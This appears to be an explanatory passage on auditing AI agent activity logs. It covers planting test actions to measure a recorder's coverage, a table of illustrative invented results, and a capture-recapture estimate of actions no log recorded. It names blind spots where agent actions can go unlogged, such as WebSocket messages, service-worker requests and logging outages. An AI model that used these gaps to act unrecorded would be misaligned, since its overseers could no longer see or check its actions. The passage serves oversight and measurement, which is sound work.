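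Weeks later, Okta staff recreated a report that the intruder had downloaded and found that their file was smaller than the size recorded in the security logs. They realised that the intruder had removed the report's filters, so the stolen version contained the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system.

### Testing a log with planted actions

Sending known values from a test page shows which kinds of traffic a recorder can miss. To measure how often it misses them, the tester repeats each kind of action many times, using a different value each time, such as the draft text "test-0417". The tester keeps a list of these values where the recorder can't change it, confirms on the server that each action happened, and then searches the finished log for the values.

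*Auditable Agents* (2026) separates two measures that suit this test. Action coverage is about whether an action appears in the record at all, and record fidelity is about whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. Invented results for one recorder might be:

| Planted action | Number | In the log | With enough detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click that sends a POST | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WebSocket message | 50 | 50 | 46 |
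| Request from a service worker | 50 | 41 | 41 |
| Request sent as the page closes | 50 | 43 | 30 |
| Total | 250 | 234 | 217 |

Coverage is 234/250 (93.6%), and 217 of the 234 entries (92.7%) have enough detail. The separate rows are more useful than the totals, which depend on how many actions of each kind the tester planted. The log caught all 100 clicks in the first row, so the true miss rate for such clicks is probably below about 3%, but it may not be zero. The tester should include crashes and lost connections, and repeat the search on the redacted log to see how much detail the redaction removes.

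In ordinary sessions, nobody knows how many actions there were. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a browser log and a before-and-after comparison of the shop's database have 40 changes in common, with 10 others only in the browser log and 4 only in the database comparison. The estimated number missing from both is:

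10 × 4 / 40 = 1

The browser log recorded 40 of the 44 changes that the database comparison found. If it recorded the same share of all changes, its 50 entries imply a total of 55. The two records combined contain 54, so under that assumption both missed one change.

Theodoro tested a version of this method by replaying agents' sessions while shutting down and restarting the software that collected the logs. The method gives a range that should contain the true number of actions 95% of the time, and it did so in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, and counting those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300. When the method used only the two activity logs, which lost entries in the same outages, and not the record of the final data, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

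The estimate can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost actions that left no trace in the final data slightly more often than other actions, and the range was right only 18.7% of the time. A browser recorder that ignores WebSockets could cause the same error. If a page used a WebSocket to send payments straight to another company, the payments would be missing from both the browser log and the shop's database, so the estimate would not include them.
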